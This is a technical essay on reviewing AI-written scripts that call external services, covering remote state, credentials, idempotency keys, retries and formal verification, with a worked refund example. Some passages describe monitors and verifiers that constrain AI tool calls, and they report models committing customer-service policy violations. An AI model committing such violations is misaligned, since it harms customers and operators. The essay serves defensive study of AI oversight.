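# External API calls and remote state as opaque effects in code-based AI plans

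## What a reviewer sees when a plan calls an outside service

A code-based plan is a script that an AI system writes and that a person or another program reviews before it runs. These scripts often contain external calls, which send requests to systems outside the script, such as web services, databases or third-party tools. The script determines what each call requests, but the result also depends on the data the other system holds when the request arrives, the permissions it grants, and server code that the reviewer usually cannot inspect. A reviewer can therefore understand every line of a four-line script and still be unsure how much money it will move.

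### Planning, review and execution as separate jobs

Separating the plan from its execution is an established proposal in AI safety. In Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, generative models propose competing plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments. Drexler contrasted this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may stay hidden inside it. These parts are roles, so the same large model could in principle fill all of them. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds that the executing systems should work on bounded tasks with defined authority and resources.

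All this relies on plans that someone can read. Drexler says that downstream components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, and that humans may be able to as well, "with caveats". His everyday example is travel planning, where the bounded task is making reservations. Even there, an itinerary can be clear to everyone who reads it, but whether the traveler gets the seat depends on what the airline's computer holds at the moment of booking.

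Agent designs differ in how much of a plan exists before execution starts. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) contrasts ReAct with ReWOO. A ReAct agent chooses one tool call, reasons about the result, and then chooses the next. ReWOO compiles a structured list of the function calls it will need before running any of them. A reviewer can therefore read a whole ReWOO plan in advance, but can only review a ReAct agent's next step, with the results of earlier steps available.

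### Why plans are now often scripts

A language model relies on an application to reach a payment service or a calendar. In ordinary tool calling, as OpenAI describes it to developers, the model outputs a function name and arguments, the developer's application executes the call and returns the result, and the model then answers or makes another call. These messages are usually written in JSON, a plain notation for structured data. Many of the tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024 to let AI systems discover and call tools.

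When results are large, the loop uses many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each result has to pass through the model's context window, which holds a limited amount of text. In an example from Anthropic, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce record. The transcript goes through the model twice, once when the model reads it and again when the model writes it out, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A script moves the transcript between the two services without showing it to the model.

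The network company Cloudflare published this approach in *Code Mode* (September 2025). Its engineers turned MCP tools into a programming interface and had the model write code against it. Anthropic released a similar feature two months later, and its *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) works through a typical case in which a manager wants to know which of 20 team members overspent their travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model fetches each person's expenses in turn, reads more than 2,000 line items and adds them up itself. The new feature lets it write one Python script that fetches everything, does the sums and prints the names of the two or three people who overspent. Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297.

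By April 2026, Cloudflare had put its whole interface behind two tools, one for searching the documentation and one for executing code (InfoQ, 2026). In *Code Mode*, a second Cloudflare post with that name, Matt Carey writes that the tools cover over 2,500 operations and that the code "acts as a compact plan", which is close to how a reviewer would treat it. In OpenAI's version, the model writes JavaScript.

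In the vendors' figures, scripts help on some tasks but not others. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current documentation for the feature, reports about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On customer-service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by roughly 8 percent.

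In an independent comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark, once with JSON calls and once with scripts. Scripts did as well or better for 11 of the 14. The average over all 14 was slightly lower for scripts, 77.0 percent against 78.6, because three older OpenAI models kept writing Python with broken line breaks that would not run. The paper describes JSON calls as still the dominant interface in deployed agents, though the use of scripts is spreading.

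The functions in their test were stubs that returned their own arguments, and no outside service took part. The experiment therefore measures whether models write the right requests, not what those requests would do to a live system. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and pass it to a second function. Its script called the circumference function, discarded the result and calculated 2π × 7 itself. A script that needs a list of somebody's payments couldn't do the same, because no formula produces that list.

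None of these products is itself a review procedure, but a developer could add a review to Anthropic's. In the sequence Anthropic describes, its model, Claude, writes the script, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) starts it, and the run pauses at each call to one of the developer's tools until the developer's application returns a result. The application receives the text of the script with the first such call, so the review could happen before that call goes out. The reviewer would have to be quick, because after about four minutes without a result, the waiting call fails inside the script with a timeout error, and Claude "typically retries the call".

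### Requests, replies and effects

An external call begins with a request, a message that names an operation and supplies its arguments. The service normally replies with data or a report of success or failure. On the web, each request also has a method that indicates what the sender wants. According to *HTTP request methods* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, GET requests a copy of something, while POST submits something and often changes the server's state. Engineers call GET "safe" because the client requests no change, but MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that the server can still alter its own state, for instance by keeping logs or statistics.

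Remote state is the data and settings that the called system holds when the request arrives. An effect is a lasting change that a call makes outside the script, such as a charge, a deletion or a sent message. A lookup returns a reply but has, for practical purposes, no effect. A payment can go through just as the connection drops, so the script gets no reply even though the charge was made.

Most services also require a credential, a secret such as an access token that shows on whose behalf the request is made and what the sender may do. The credential seldom appears in the script. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a store in which users register their tokens once, and the platform then adds the right one to each connection. Cloudflare's server, according to Carey, limits the token to the permissions that the user approved when connecting. Keeping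 secrets out of generated code is good practice, since a script cannot leak a token it never holds. It also means that the user granted the permissions before the script existed, and that a reviewer who has only the script cannot look them up.

A tool contract is the set of promises about a call to a service: what inputs it accepts, what effects it will have, whether it is safe to repeat, and how to check the outcome afterwards. A reviewer who reads "refund" in a script and assumes money will go back to a customer is relying on that contract, even if nobody has written it down.

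Three more terms describe how a call's result can vary while its text stays the same. An operation is idempotent if repeating it leaves the same state as doing it once. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, deletion is idempotent, but POST is not guaranteed to be. Nondeterminism means that the same script, run again on what looks like the same input, can give a different result because something outside the text, such as the timing of replies, has changed. Environment drift is change in remote state, permissions, tool definitions or server behaviour between review and execution.

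Sandboxes restrict how generated code can reach outside services. Cloudflare runs the code with no file system and with outside connections off by default. OpenAI's runtime has no direct network access, and programs reach external systems only through tools the developer has enabled. A reviewer can therefore tell from the list of tools which services the script can contact. But a refund takes place in the payment company's database, outside the sandbox's control.

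### A refund script

Suppose a customer complains of having paid twice for the same invoice, and a company's AI system proposes this script to put it right:

```python
charges = payments.list_charges(invoice="INV-7")
duplicates = charges[1:]
for charge in duplicates: payments.refund(charge.id)
email.send_to_customer(invoice="INV-7", text="We have refunded your duplicate payment.")
```

The first line requests all charges on invoice INV-7 from the payment service. The second selects every charge after the first as a duplicate. The third refunds each duplicate, and the fourth sends the customer a message. At the time of review, the service has two charges of $120 on the invoice: ch_1, the original, and ch_2, the duplicate. Everyone involved wants only ch_2 refunded.

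A careful reviewer can see from these lines that the script uses only three operations (list, refund, and email). The script names one invoice, which the reviewer can compare with the customer's complaint. The refund line passes no amount, so the size of each refund depends on the service's default. If the refund function raises an error when it fails, the script stops before sending the email. If the function only returns a failure message, the script ignores it and emails the customer about a refund that did not happen.

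A reviewer can also find mistakes in the reasoning. Nothing in the second line compares amounts or dates, so a customer who had paid in two instalments would get the second one back. If the list held only one charge, the loop would do nothing and the email would still go out. The strongest argument for writing plans in code is that reviewers can catch such errors, since, as Anthropic puts it, the loops and conditions are explicit rather than implicit in the model's reasoning. The reviewer can send the script back and ask for two more checks.

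The charge ID "ch_2" does not appear in the script. The script contains a rule for choosing charges, and a person who approves the script approves that rule. The alternative is to split the work into steps. In Carey's example of an agent that sets up protection against network attacks, the agent first runs a script that lists the existing settings, and the model sees the result before it writes the next script. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the company's guide for developers, recommends a similar split for anything that writes data or needs approval. By default, the model should make such calls directly, outside the program, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". For the refund, a program would list the charges and pick out the duplicates, and a separate call containing ch_2 would then issue the refund. The extra step adds little work for one invoice. For a batch of several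 hundred, it brings back many of the round trips that scripts exist to remove, which makes it tempting to approve the rule instead.

In the single-script form, these questions remain open after the most careful reading:

- Which charges will the third line refund?
- Under whose authority will the payment service act, and does that authority cover refunds?
- What else will the server do when it receives a refund request?
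- Could the same refund call run twice?
- Will the facts that the reviewer checked still hold when the script runs?

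## Why the text of a call does not fix its effect

The refund script leaves its reviewer with questions about things that the payment service supplies only when a call arrives. One way to set them out is to write the result of an external call as a function of five inputs:

```
(reply, effect) = F(request, state, permissions, server code, other requests)
```

The state is the remote state when the request arrives, and the permissions are those of the credential sent with it. The server code is the version the service is running at that moment, and the other requests are those it handles at about the same time. Of the five, the script supplies only the request, and sometimes only part of it, because a later request can contain data from an earlier reply. For instance, the refund line sends the IDs that `list_charges` returned.

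| Input | What a reviewer can settle in advance |
|---|---|
| Request | The operation and any constants, such as INV-7, but not arguments taken from earlier replies |
| State | Its value at the time of review, which may change before the run |
| Permissions | Their current extent, if the reviewer can look them up; the account's owner can still change them |
| Server code | At most a version of the interface, where the service lets callers name one |
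| Other requests | Nothing, unless the service offers locks or lets callers attach conditions to a write |

A reviewer who lacks some of these inputs has to consider a set of possible results. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a framework in which an AI agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each call, and it defines a tool by such a set. The tool is a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds for every state s′ the system may pass through when a call with input i starts in state s. The relation has to cover changes that the call doesn't cause, since a price may move or a hotel may cancel while the call is running.

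### One script, three outcomes

Here is what the refund script does in three remote states, with the same text, credential and server code each time. The original charge, ch_1, and the duplicate, ch_2, are $120 each.

| Remote state | List returned | Charges refunded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two charges, oldest first | ch_1, ch_2 | ch_2 | $120 |
| A legitimate third charge of $80 | ch_1, ch_2, ch_3 | ch_2, ch_3 | $200 |
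| Two charges, newest first | ch_2, ch_1 | ch_1 | $120 |

Only the top row shows the result everyone wanted. With the extra $80 charge, the customer gets a later purchase free. With the list reversed, the amount is right, but the script refunds the original payment and keeps the duplicate. The customer may not mind unless the two payments came from different cards, but the company's books will show the wrong payment as valid. If the list is reversed and also contains the $80 charge, the script refunds both $120 payments.

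None of these runs raises an error, and the customer receives the same email after each. A better script would sort the charges by date and refund only the later ones that are for the same amount as the oldest. This gives the right answer in all three states, but it would still refund a second, genuine purchase at the same price. Careful code reduces the number of states in which a script goes wrong, but the reviewer still has to know something about the data to tell whether any are left.

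### The same script with another credential

The token can also change the effect, even if the two charges and their oldest-first order stay the same. If the token allows reading but not refunds, the service returns the list but the refund fails. A token that covers several subsidiaries can cause a less obvious problem. Two subsidiaries may each have an invoice numbered INV-7. If the service searches every account the token can reach, the list will include a payment for the other subsidiary's invoice, and the loop will refund it.

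The classic account of this kind of failure is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler permission to write in a system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

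The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but according to Hardy, "it became wrong when we added home files license". A reviewer of the compiler's source would have found no faulty line. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and it could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. An AI-written script is in a similar position when a user asks for a refund on one account and the platform attaches a company-wide token.

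Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies one resource and authorises its use. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file without having the right to use that file. The equivalent here is a token that authorises only a refund of ch_2. Somebody can issue that token only after a separate lookup has identified the duplicate.

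### What the server does besides the request

Server code can do more than the name of an operation suggests. Many databases support cascading deletes, in which removing one record also removes the records that refer to it, so a call that deletes a customer may delete the customer's invoices. Databases can also contain triggers, pieces of code that run whenever certain data changes. A refund might set off a trigger that takes back loyalty points.

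Other effects occur outside the service. A webhook is a request that a service sends to another system when some event occurs. Refunding ch_1 could trigger a webhook to an accounting program, which then reopens the invoice and sends the customer a reminder to pay. The sandbox around the script cannot control which systems the payment service contacts. The company's staff may have set up the webhook years earlier, so the payment provider's documentation would not mention it.

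Some services put work in a queue and immediately reply that they have accepted the request, which on the web is status code 202. The work may finish a minute later, or it may fail. If the refund function treats "accepted" as success, the script tells the customer that the refund succeeded while it is still in the queue, and the script has ended by the time the service rejects it. Ciliberto and colleagues allow for this by including in-progress states in their models of payment tools, as well as completed and failed ones.

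### Why the same request can get different replies

Order is a common source of nondeterminism. A database query that does not specify an order may return rows in any order, and the order can change when the database is reorganised or upgraded. The script's `charges[1:]` depends on the order of the charges, but the script does not specify one.

Services return long lists in pages, and the data can change between requests. Suppose a service sends 150 charges, newest first, 100 at a time. If a new charge arrives after the script has read the first page, every older charge moves down one place, and the last charge on the first page appears again at the top of the second. If someone deletes a charge from the first page, the 101st charge moves up onto that page, which the script has already read, so the script misses it. Some services avoid these problems by giving the caller a marker for the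 last item read.

If a script selects "today's charges", the result depends on when the script runs and possibly on the server's time zone. When a script creates a record, the service usually generates its ID, so a trial run and the real run will have different IDs, and a reviewer cannot check the real one beforehand.

Other people can also change the remote state. A support agent might refund ch_2 by hand while the script is working through its list. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that "reported availability is not a reservation", because the queried data may change independently of the query.

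Large services also keep copies of their data, called replicas, on several machines. A write may reach one replica before the others, so a read that goes to another replica can miss it. Services whose reads may miss recent writes for a while are called eventually consistent. If ch_2 has not yet reached the replica that answers `list_charges`, the script receives only ch_1, refunds nothing and still sends the email. The same script would have worked if run again a few seconds later.

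### Remote calls that look like local ones

All of this is easy to overlook in a script, where `payments.refund(charge.id)` looks like any other function call. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994) that this resemblance is harmful. Many engineers at the time hoped to write programs without regard to where each part would run, and to move parts between machines later. The paper objected that in distributed computing, the caller knows nothing about the recipient except that it supports a particular interface.

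According to the paper, local and remote calls differ in latency, memory access, partial failure and concurrency. At the time, remote calls took between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as long as local ones. Waldo and colleagues thought engineers might one day hide the differences in latency and memory access, but saw no way, even in principle, to hide partial failure or concurrency. In a partial failure, one machine or network link fails while the rest keep working, and no central authority can tell the caller which one failed. Local failures either stop the whole program or are visible to the operating system.

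Retrying a request can delete another client's data if a reply is lost and that client changes the same entry before the retry. Suppose a program has to remove a name from a shared directory, and it repeats the request until a reply confirms success. The directory removes the name, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. Meanwhile, another client adds the same name back. The program tries again and deletes the other client's entry. The loop would be correct if the program were the directory's only user. A better implementation of the directory would not help, because the interface has no operation for locking it.

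"A Note on Distributed Computing" (1994) used Sun's network file system, NFS, as its evidence from practice. Programs used the ordinary operations to open, read and write NFS files, even though the files were on another machine. Administrators could let server failures reach the programs, which were not written to expect them and could corrupt their files. Or they could make programs wait for the server to return, but then one crash could freeze many workstations. Networks have become much faster since 1994, but neither partial failure nor concurrency depends on speed, so the argument still applies to a script that calls a payment service.

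One objection is that local library calls are opaque too. A reviewer who sees a call to a sorting function doesn't read the function's source, and popular libraries run to many thousands of lines. In practice, reviewers may well give local and remote calls the same scrutiny.

Someone can read local code and pin it, which means recording the exact version, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that the code that runs is the code that was inspected. Anyone can then run it repeatedly on chosen inputs. None of this is possible with a remote service whose provider can replace the code at any time. Pinning does not make code correct, and it does not fix the behavior of a library function that reads the clock or sends its own request, so such a function has to count as an external call. A remote system can also be as predictable as a local library, as with a test database on a rented machine,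 if its software and contents are frozen and nobody else can write to it.

### How program verification treats an unknown call

When researchers prove a program correct, their standard rule for calls to code they cannot see is to assume the worst. Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, explains this rule with a statement called `havoc`, which gives a variable an arbitrary value. After `havoc x`, a proof can no longer use anything previously known about `x`.

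In an example from LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, an EPFL course page, a program with variables x, y and z sets y to 0 and x to 2, calls a procedure that adds 1 to y, and then asserts that x is still 2. If the specification gives only the new value of y, the verifier has to apply `havoc` to all three variables, which discards their known values, and then restore only the information about y. The assertion about x fails, even though the procedure never changes x. Adding `modifies y` to the specification fixes this because the verifier then keeps the value of x.

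In general, a procedure's contract has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, a list of what the procedure may modify, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Leino replaces each call by a check of the precondition, a `havoc` of everything on the list and of the outputs, and an assumption that the postcondition holds. To be sure of some property Q after the call, one therefore has to prove

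```
Pre and, for all values of the modified variables and outputs: (Post implies Q)
```

Without a contract, the list contains everything and the postcondition guarantees nothing, so Q has to hold whatever the call does. Unknown code can also use anything the caller passes to it. *Soft Contract Verification* (2013) handles this by assuming that an unknown function may call any function it receives, with arbitrary arguments. Contracts keep this assumption from making every analysis useless.

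Suppose the payment service has the following contract. `list_charges` modifies nothing and returns every charge on the invoice, oldest first. `refund` requires a charge that exists and has not been refunded, modifies only that charge, and leaves it refunded in full. The property to prove is that the script refunds only charges with the same amount as the oldest one. The contract rules out the reversed list but not the $80 charge, since it allows any number of charges of any size. The proof therefore fails, and a verifier could report the $80 charge as a counterexample. Once the developer adds a comparison of amounts, the proof succeeds for every list that fits the contract, including lists that no reviewer thought of.

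But the contract is a premise of that proof. If the real service returns the newest charge first, the proof is still valid and the script still refunds ch_1. Ordinary verification also checks the called procedure against its contract. Leino's method examines the procedure's code to confirm that it establishes the postcondition and changes only the listed global variables. A company that calls an outside payment service cannot do this because it doesn't have the code. A webhook that reopens an invoice is the kind of unlisted change that the check would have found.

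### Verified plans for AI systems

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to plans written by language models. The model writes a plan in a small dedicated language, and the system checks it with Dafny, the verifier described in Leino's lecture notes, before calling any tool. In one example, the plan looks up an airline reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The airline's policy also forbids cancelling once a flight has been flown. The plan doesn't check for this, so the verifier rejects it and the model has to repair it.

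The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks, most of them in airline and retail customer service, and found no policy violations. Without any safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 on the 50 airline tasks. In a comparison on the airline tasks, most of the reduction came from a monitor that checks each call as the model proposes it. Adding verification to a plain plan reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, and adding the monitor then reduced them to zero. Some plans in these tests were only partly verified, and the model could depart from its plan. A script that runs exactly as written could not, so verification may help more there than these figures suggest.

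A language model wrote the contracts, which were then corrected by hand. This took a few hours per benchmark, and the researchers fixed further mistakes while auditing the results. One limitation that He and colleagues list is that verification assumes the contracts describe the tools faithfully. Their monitor checks each reply against the postcondition. If a reply fails, the monitor stops everything because the verification can no longer be trusted, but by then the call has already had its effect.

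*ToolGate* (2026) also checks a postcondition after each call, but its published algorithm responds to a failure by trying another tool. This is sensible for a search, but a payment tool could have moved the money and still returned a malformed reply. The algorithm does not check whether this happened before it tries the next tool.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the most exact statement of the condition on contracts. Let E(i, s, s′) hold for every state that a call can actually reach, and D(i, s, s′) for every state that it can reach in the model. Wherever the model permits the call, E must imply D. Given this condition and a few assumptions about the checking system, they prove that the agreed constraints hold at every instant, even if the agent is malicious. The proof checker has no access to E, so it can't detect a violation of the condition. If a provider introduces a new fee, a call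 could exceed a budget even though every proof is correct. Allowing more possibilities in the model, such as charges in any order, makes it safer, but then fewer useful things can be proved from it. Their system checks one call at a time, not a whole script, but a proof about a script would need the same condition for each of its calls.

*Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) proposes executable specifications for a payment interface, and discusses a script in which a language model reads a message and works out "half of the bill" before transferring it. Before any money moves, a symbolic analysis can find that the script might violate a precondition. For the refund script, a precondition that the charge exists and has not yet been refunded is true in all three states, so all three runs would pass this kind of check.

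In *Contract2Tool* (2026), a model predicts a tool's contract, meaning its preconditions and effects, from whatever evidence is available. A second step cleans up synonyms, duplicates and malformed entries so that a program can use the contract. The prediction can still be wrong about the tool, and published tool descriptions do not always match the code behind them.

### What narrow permissions can do

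A company that can't verify the server might prefer to restrict the credential rather than work out exactly what the server does. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for this approach. It studies calls to code that has no available source or specification and may be hostile. In its main example, a shop passes its account to an unknown buyer and calls the buyer's `pay` method. Anyone with the account can pay in, but withdrawing also requires a key. If the buyer has no way to reach the key, and the shop's own code never leaks it, the call cannot reduce the shop's balance, whatever `pay` does.

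This guarantee is strong and needs no contract for the buyer's code, but it doesn't establish whether the buyer paid. To check that, the shop has to compare its balance before and after the call, and it sends the goods only if the difference equals the price.

The refund script's permissions also limit its effect without determining which charge it refunds. Suppose its token allows refunds only on INV-7, up to $120 in total. When the $80 charge is present, the script refunds ch_2 and the service rejects the second refund, so the cap prevents a loss. When the list is reversed, the script refunds ch_1, which the token permits because the charge is on INV-7 and within the limit.

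Even the bound depends on the rest of the service. Drossopoulou and colleagues compare versions of the account with the same withdrawal method, which requires the key. In one version, a separate method lets any client replace the key. An attacker can set a new key and use it to withdraw the money, even though the withdrawal method is safe on its own. Similarly, a token that cannot issue refunds restricts little if it can edit the account's list of authorised users.

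## Lost replies, retries and idempotency

The refund script calls `payments.refund` once for each duplicate charge, but the payment service may receive the same request more than once. A client library might resend it after a timeout, a queue might deliver it twice, or an employee might rerun the script after a crash. Whether a repeated request costs anyone money depends on the operation.

### Operations that can run twice

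Treat an operation as a function f that takes the state of a system, s, and gives the state afterwards. The operation is idempotent if, for every s,

```
f(f(s)) = f(s)
```

Setting a spending limit to 100 satisfies the equation because the limit is 100 after one request or two, but raising the limit by 100 does not, because a second request raises it again. A full refund is idempotent if the service refuses to refund a charge it has already refunded. A partial refund of $40 on a $120 charge is not idempotent, since a second request can return another $40.

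The equation describes the state, so the replies to repeated requests can still differ. ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* gives the example of a deletion that returns status 204 (success) the first time and 404 (not found) the second, although the record is gone after both. A difference like this can make the refund script fail. Suppose the refund succeeds, but the reply is lost and the client library repeats the request. The service replies that the charge has already been refunded, the function raises an error, and the script stops before it emails the customer.

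The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for web requests, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, June 2022), defines "safe" methods, such as GET, and "idempotent" ones, for which several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. According to MDN, the idempotent methods include all the safe ones, DELETE, and PUT, which replaces a record. PATCH, which changes part of a record, is no more guaranteed to be idempotent than POST. In June 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a safe and idempotent method that resembles POST, so a service no longer needs POST for a search with a long list of conditions.

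A service may not follow these definitions. Web server software cannot enforce safety, as MDN points out, so it depends on the application's developer. A reviewer who reads `payments.refund(charge.id)` also can't tell from the call which HTTP method the library uses or whether the service behaves as that method should.

### What idempotency does not promise

An idempotent operation can be destructive. For example, deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) destroys its data and leaves the same state whether the request arrives once or five times. A reviewer who sees "idempotent" in a tool's description learns that repeating a request should have no further effect, but not what harm the first request can do.

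A retry can also undo another client's change, as it did in the shared directory that Waldo and colleagues described. Suppose client A sets a spending limit to 100, but the reply gets lost. Client B then sets the limit to 50. A's library repeats the original request, and the limit goes back to 100. Both operations are idempotent, but the equation describes two A requests in a row, and here B's request came between them. If f is A's request and g is B's, the result is f(g(f(s))), with a limit of 100, instead of g(f(s)), with a limit of 50. MDN's statement that repeated requests do no harm if the method is idempotent is true of the intended effect, and only if nobody else writes in between.

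A script may not be idempotent even if each of its steps is. Suppose a script copies the current limit into a field named "previous limit" and then sets the current limit to 50. If the limit starts at 100, the first run records 100 as the previous limit. A second run records 50, and the original value is lost. Anyone who plans to rerun a script after a crash therefore has to check the whole sequence, which a reviewer can do by reading the code.

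### What a timeout can mean

When a call times out, the request may never have reached the service, the service may still be working on it, or the service may have carried it out but the reply was lost. The caller sees the same timeout in each case. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes this as a split between the effect channel, through which a call changes the world, and the response channel, through which the caller learns what happened.

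*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls two hidden outcomes observation-equivalent if they produce the same response with the same probability and every read returns the same result until the effect becomes visible. The paper introduces LIMBO, six simulated services that hide what happened to a request behind identical errors. Server errors can be just as ambiguous as timeouts. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns status 500 as indeterminate, because the operation may have had side effects before it failed.

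Engineers distinguish three guarantees about how often an effect happens:

- At-most-once means that the effect happens once or not at all. A client aims for this by sending the request and never repeating it.
- At-least-once means that the effect happens one or more times. A client aims for this by repeating the request until it receives a confirmation.
- Exactly-once means that the effect happens one time, neither missing nor doubled.

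A company that charges customers wants each charge to happen exactly once, but a client can't guarantee this just by choosing when to resend a request. The client can't even guarantee that a charge happens at most once, because a queue or network between the script and the service may deliver a single request twice. In Li's version of this fault, the caller receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to look for a duplicate. The usual solution, which Mansoor and colleagues adapt for AI agents, is to let the client resend requests and give the service a way to recognise and discard repeats.

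### The life of an idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise repeats. Two requests to charge the same customer $120 may be one request sent twice or two separate purchases, and the key shows which. In version 1 of Stripe's interface, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and its guide to errors, a key works as follows:

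1. The client creates a string of up to 255 characters that identifies one operation. The string can be random, or the client can derive it from an object such as a shopping cart's ID.
2. The client sends the string in a header named `Idempotency-Key`, and sends it again with every retry.
3. Once execution begins, Stripe saves the status code and body of the reply. It saves nothing if it turns the request away earlier, for example because of an invalid parameter.
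4. If another request arrives with the same key, Stripe compares the parameters and returns an error if they differ.
5. If they match, Stripe returns the saved reply without repeating the operation and adds the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. If the original is still running, the client may get status 409, and should then wait and retry with the same key.
6. After at least 24 hours, Stripe may remove the key. A request that reuses it can then start a new operation.

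In the example of the two spending limits, an idempotency key would have preserved B's change. The service would have recognised A's second request as a repeat, returned the original reply and left the limit at 50.

Version 1 also saves replies that report a server error. A client that retries after a 500 gets the same 500, even if Stripe has since repaired the operation and created the charge. Stripe sends a webhook for objects it creates this way, but a script that only repeats the call will not receive it. In version 2, Stripe tries to complete failed or partly failed work when the client retries, and returns an updated reply. Version 2's retry window is 30 days.

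Other companies keep keys for different periods. Nuvei, another payment company, keeps them for fifteen minutes, and Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* page gives a default of 24 hours in production but 120 seconds in the test environment. A retry after five minutes could therefore create a second payment in testing but not in production. A script that uses a key doesn't show how long the key is kept, so a reviewer has to look it up.

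Idempotency keys still have no common standard. *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2020) proposed one, and an IETF working group later adopted it. The current text, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), is version 08, dated 22 October 2026. It is a working draft that expires on 25 April 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and how a service should reply to a retry of a completed request is still being discussed.

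The draft would require each service to publish its rules for keys, including any expiry. It recommends status 400 for a missing key, 409 while the original request is still running and 422 for a key reused with different content. It also lists companies that already use keys in different ways. PayPal's header is `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the request body. Jena and colleagues warn that, without prior knowledge, a client "cannot assume the server will respect this request", so a service may ignore a valid key in a script.

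### One charge, two kinds of key

Here is a script that charges a customer for another invoice, INV-8, and makes up to three attempts:

```python
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        payments.create_charge(invoice="INV-8", amount=120, key="charge-INV-8")
        break
    except Timeout:
        continue
```

Another version differs only in the charging line:

```python
        payments.create_charge(invoice="INV-8", amount=120, key=str(uuid4()))
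```

`uuid4()` returns a new random identifier on each call. The original version sends the same key with all three attempts, so a service that supports idempotency keys charges the customer at most once. The random version sends a different key each time, so the service treats the attempts as three separate charges. If all three succeed but the first two replies are lost, the customer pays $360.

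A reviewer can find this mistake by reading the script. Stripe recommends random keys, but the key has to stay the same across all attempts at the same operation, and this script creates a new one on each pass through the loop. Moving `uuid4()` above the loop would fix the problem within a single run. If the script crashes and somebody restarts it, though, it creates a new key, so Stripe tells developers to store the key if they retry after a restart.

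Leaving the key out may be no better. Stripe's libraries can create keys automatically for their own retries, but each pass through this loop is a separate call to the library, and the developer has to supply the key when retrying across separate calls.

Keys derived from an object can cause the opposite error. If the customer pays INV-8 in two equal instalments on the same day, the key `charge-INV-8` makes the second look like a repeat, so the service replays the earlier success message and takes no money. If the instalments differ in amount, the service returns a visible error instead. A key such as `charge-INV-8-instalment-2` avoids both problems.

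Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and the time period, or bucket, in which the call falls. If the buckets are an hour long, an attempt at 10:59:50 and a retry at 11:00:20 get different keys, so the service can't match them. The keys can also differ if an agent rewords an email between attempts. A script approved in advance avoids this second problem as long as its message is a constant.

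In both versions of the loop, the program also gives up after three timeouts and carries on as if the customer had paid. The reviewer can ask for a final step that stops the script and reports the charge as unresolved.

### Why checking first can fail

If a service does not accept idempotency keys, the script can check whether the first request took effect before repeating it. After a timeout, it lists the charges on the invoice and charges again only if it finds none. This query, called a read-back, works when the service has either finished the original request or lost it. It can fail if there is a late commit, where the effect takes place after the caller has stopped waiting.

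In LIMBO's standard late commit, a request takes effect 90 seconds after the client sends it. The following timeline applies that delay to the charge on INV-8, with a 30-second timeout and a list of charges that is always up to date.

| Time | Without a key | With `charge-INV-8` on both requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The script sends the charge, which gets stuck in a queue | The same |
| 0:30 | The call times out | The same |
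| 0:35 | The script lists the charges and finds none | The same |
| 0:40 | The script sends the charge again, and the service takes $120 | The service takes $120 and stores the key |
| 1:30 | The original request leaves the queue, and the service takes another $120 | The service recognises the key and takes nothing |
| Total | $240 | $120 |

The read-back at 0:35 was correct, because the invoice had no charge at that moment. A key on the second request alone would not have helped either, because the service could not have linked that request to the original.

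Li proves that no amount of checking solves this problem in general. Suppose a write that is not idempotent and does not accept a key times out at time t₀. The service may never carry out the request, or it may do so after a delay δ, at t₀ + δ. Reads may lag behind writes by up to λ. A recovery policy is any rule whose actions depend only on what the caller observes. If a policy always completes the task within time T when the original request is lost, then it creates a duplicate whenever δ is greater than T + λ.

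The proof has four steps:

1. If the original request is lost, only another request can complete the task. The policy must therefore send one at some point before t₀ + T.
2. If the original is merely late, and later than T + λ, it has had no visible effect by then. Every read so far has returned the same result as in the world where the request was lost.
3. The policy acts only on what it observes, so it sends the second request in this world too.
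4. The original request then takes effect as well, which makes two.

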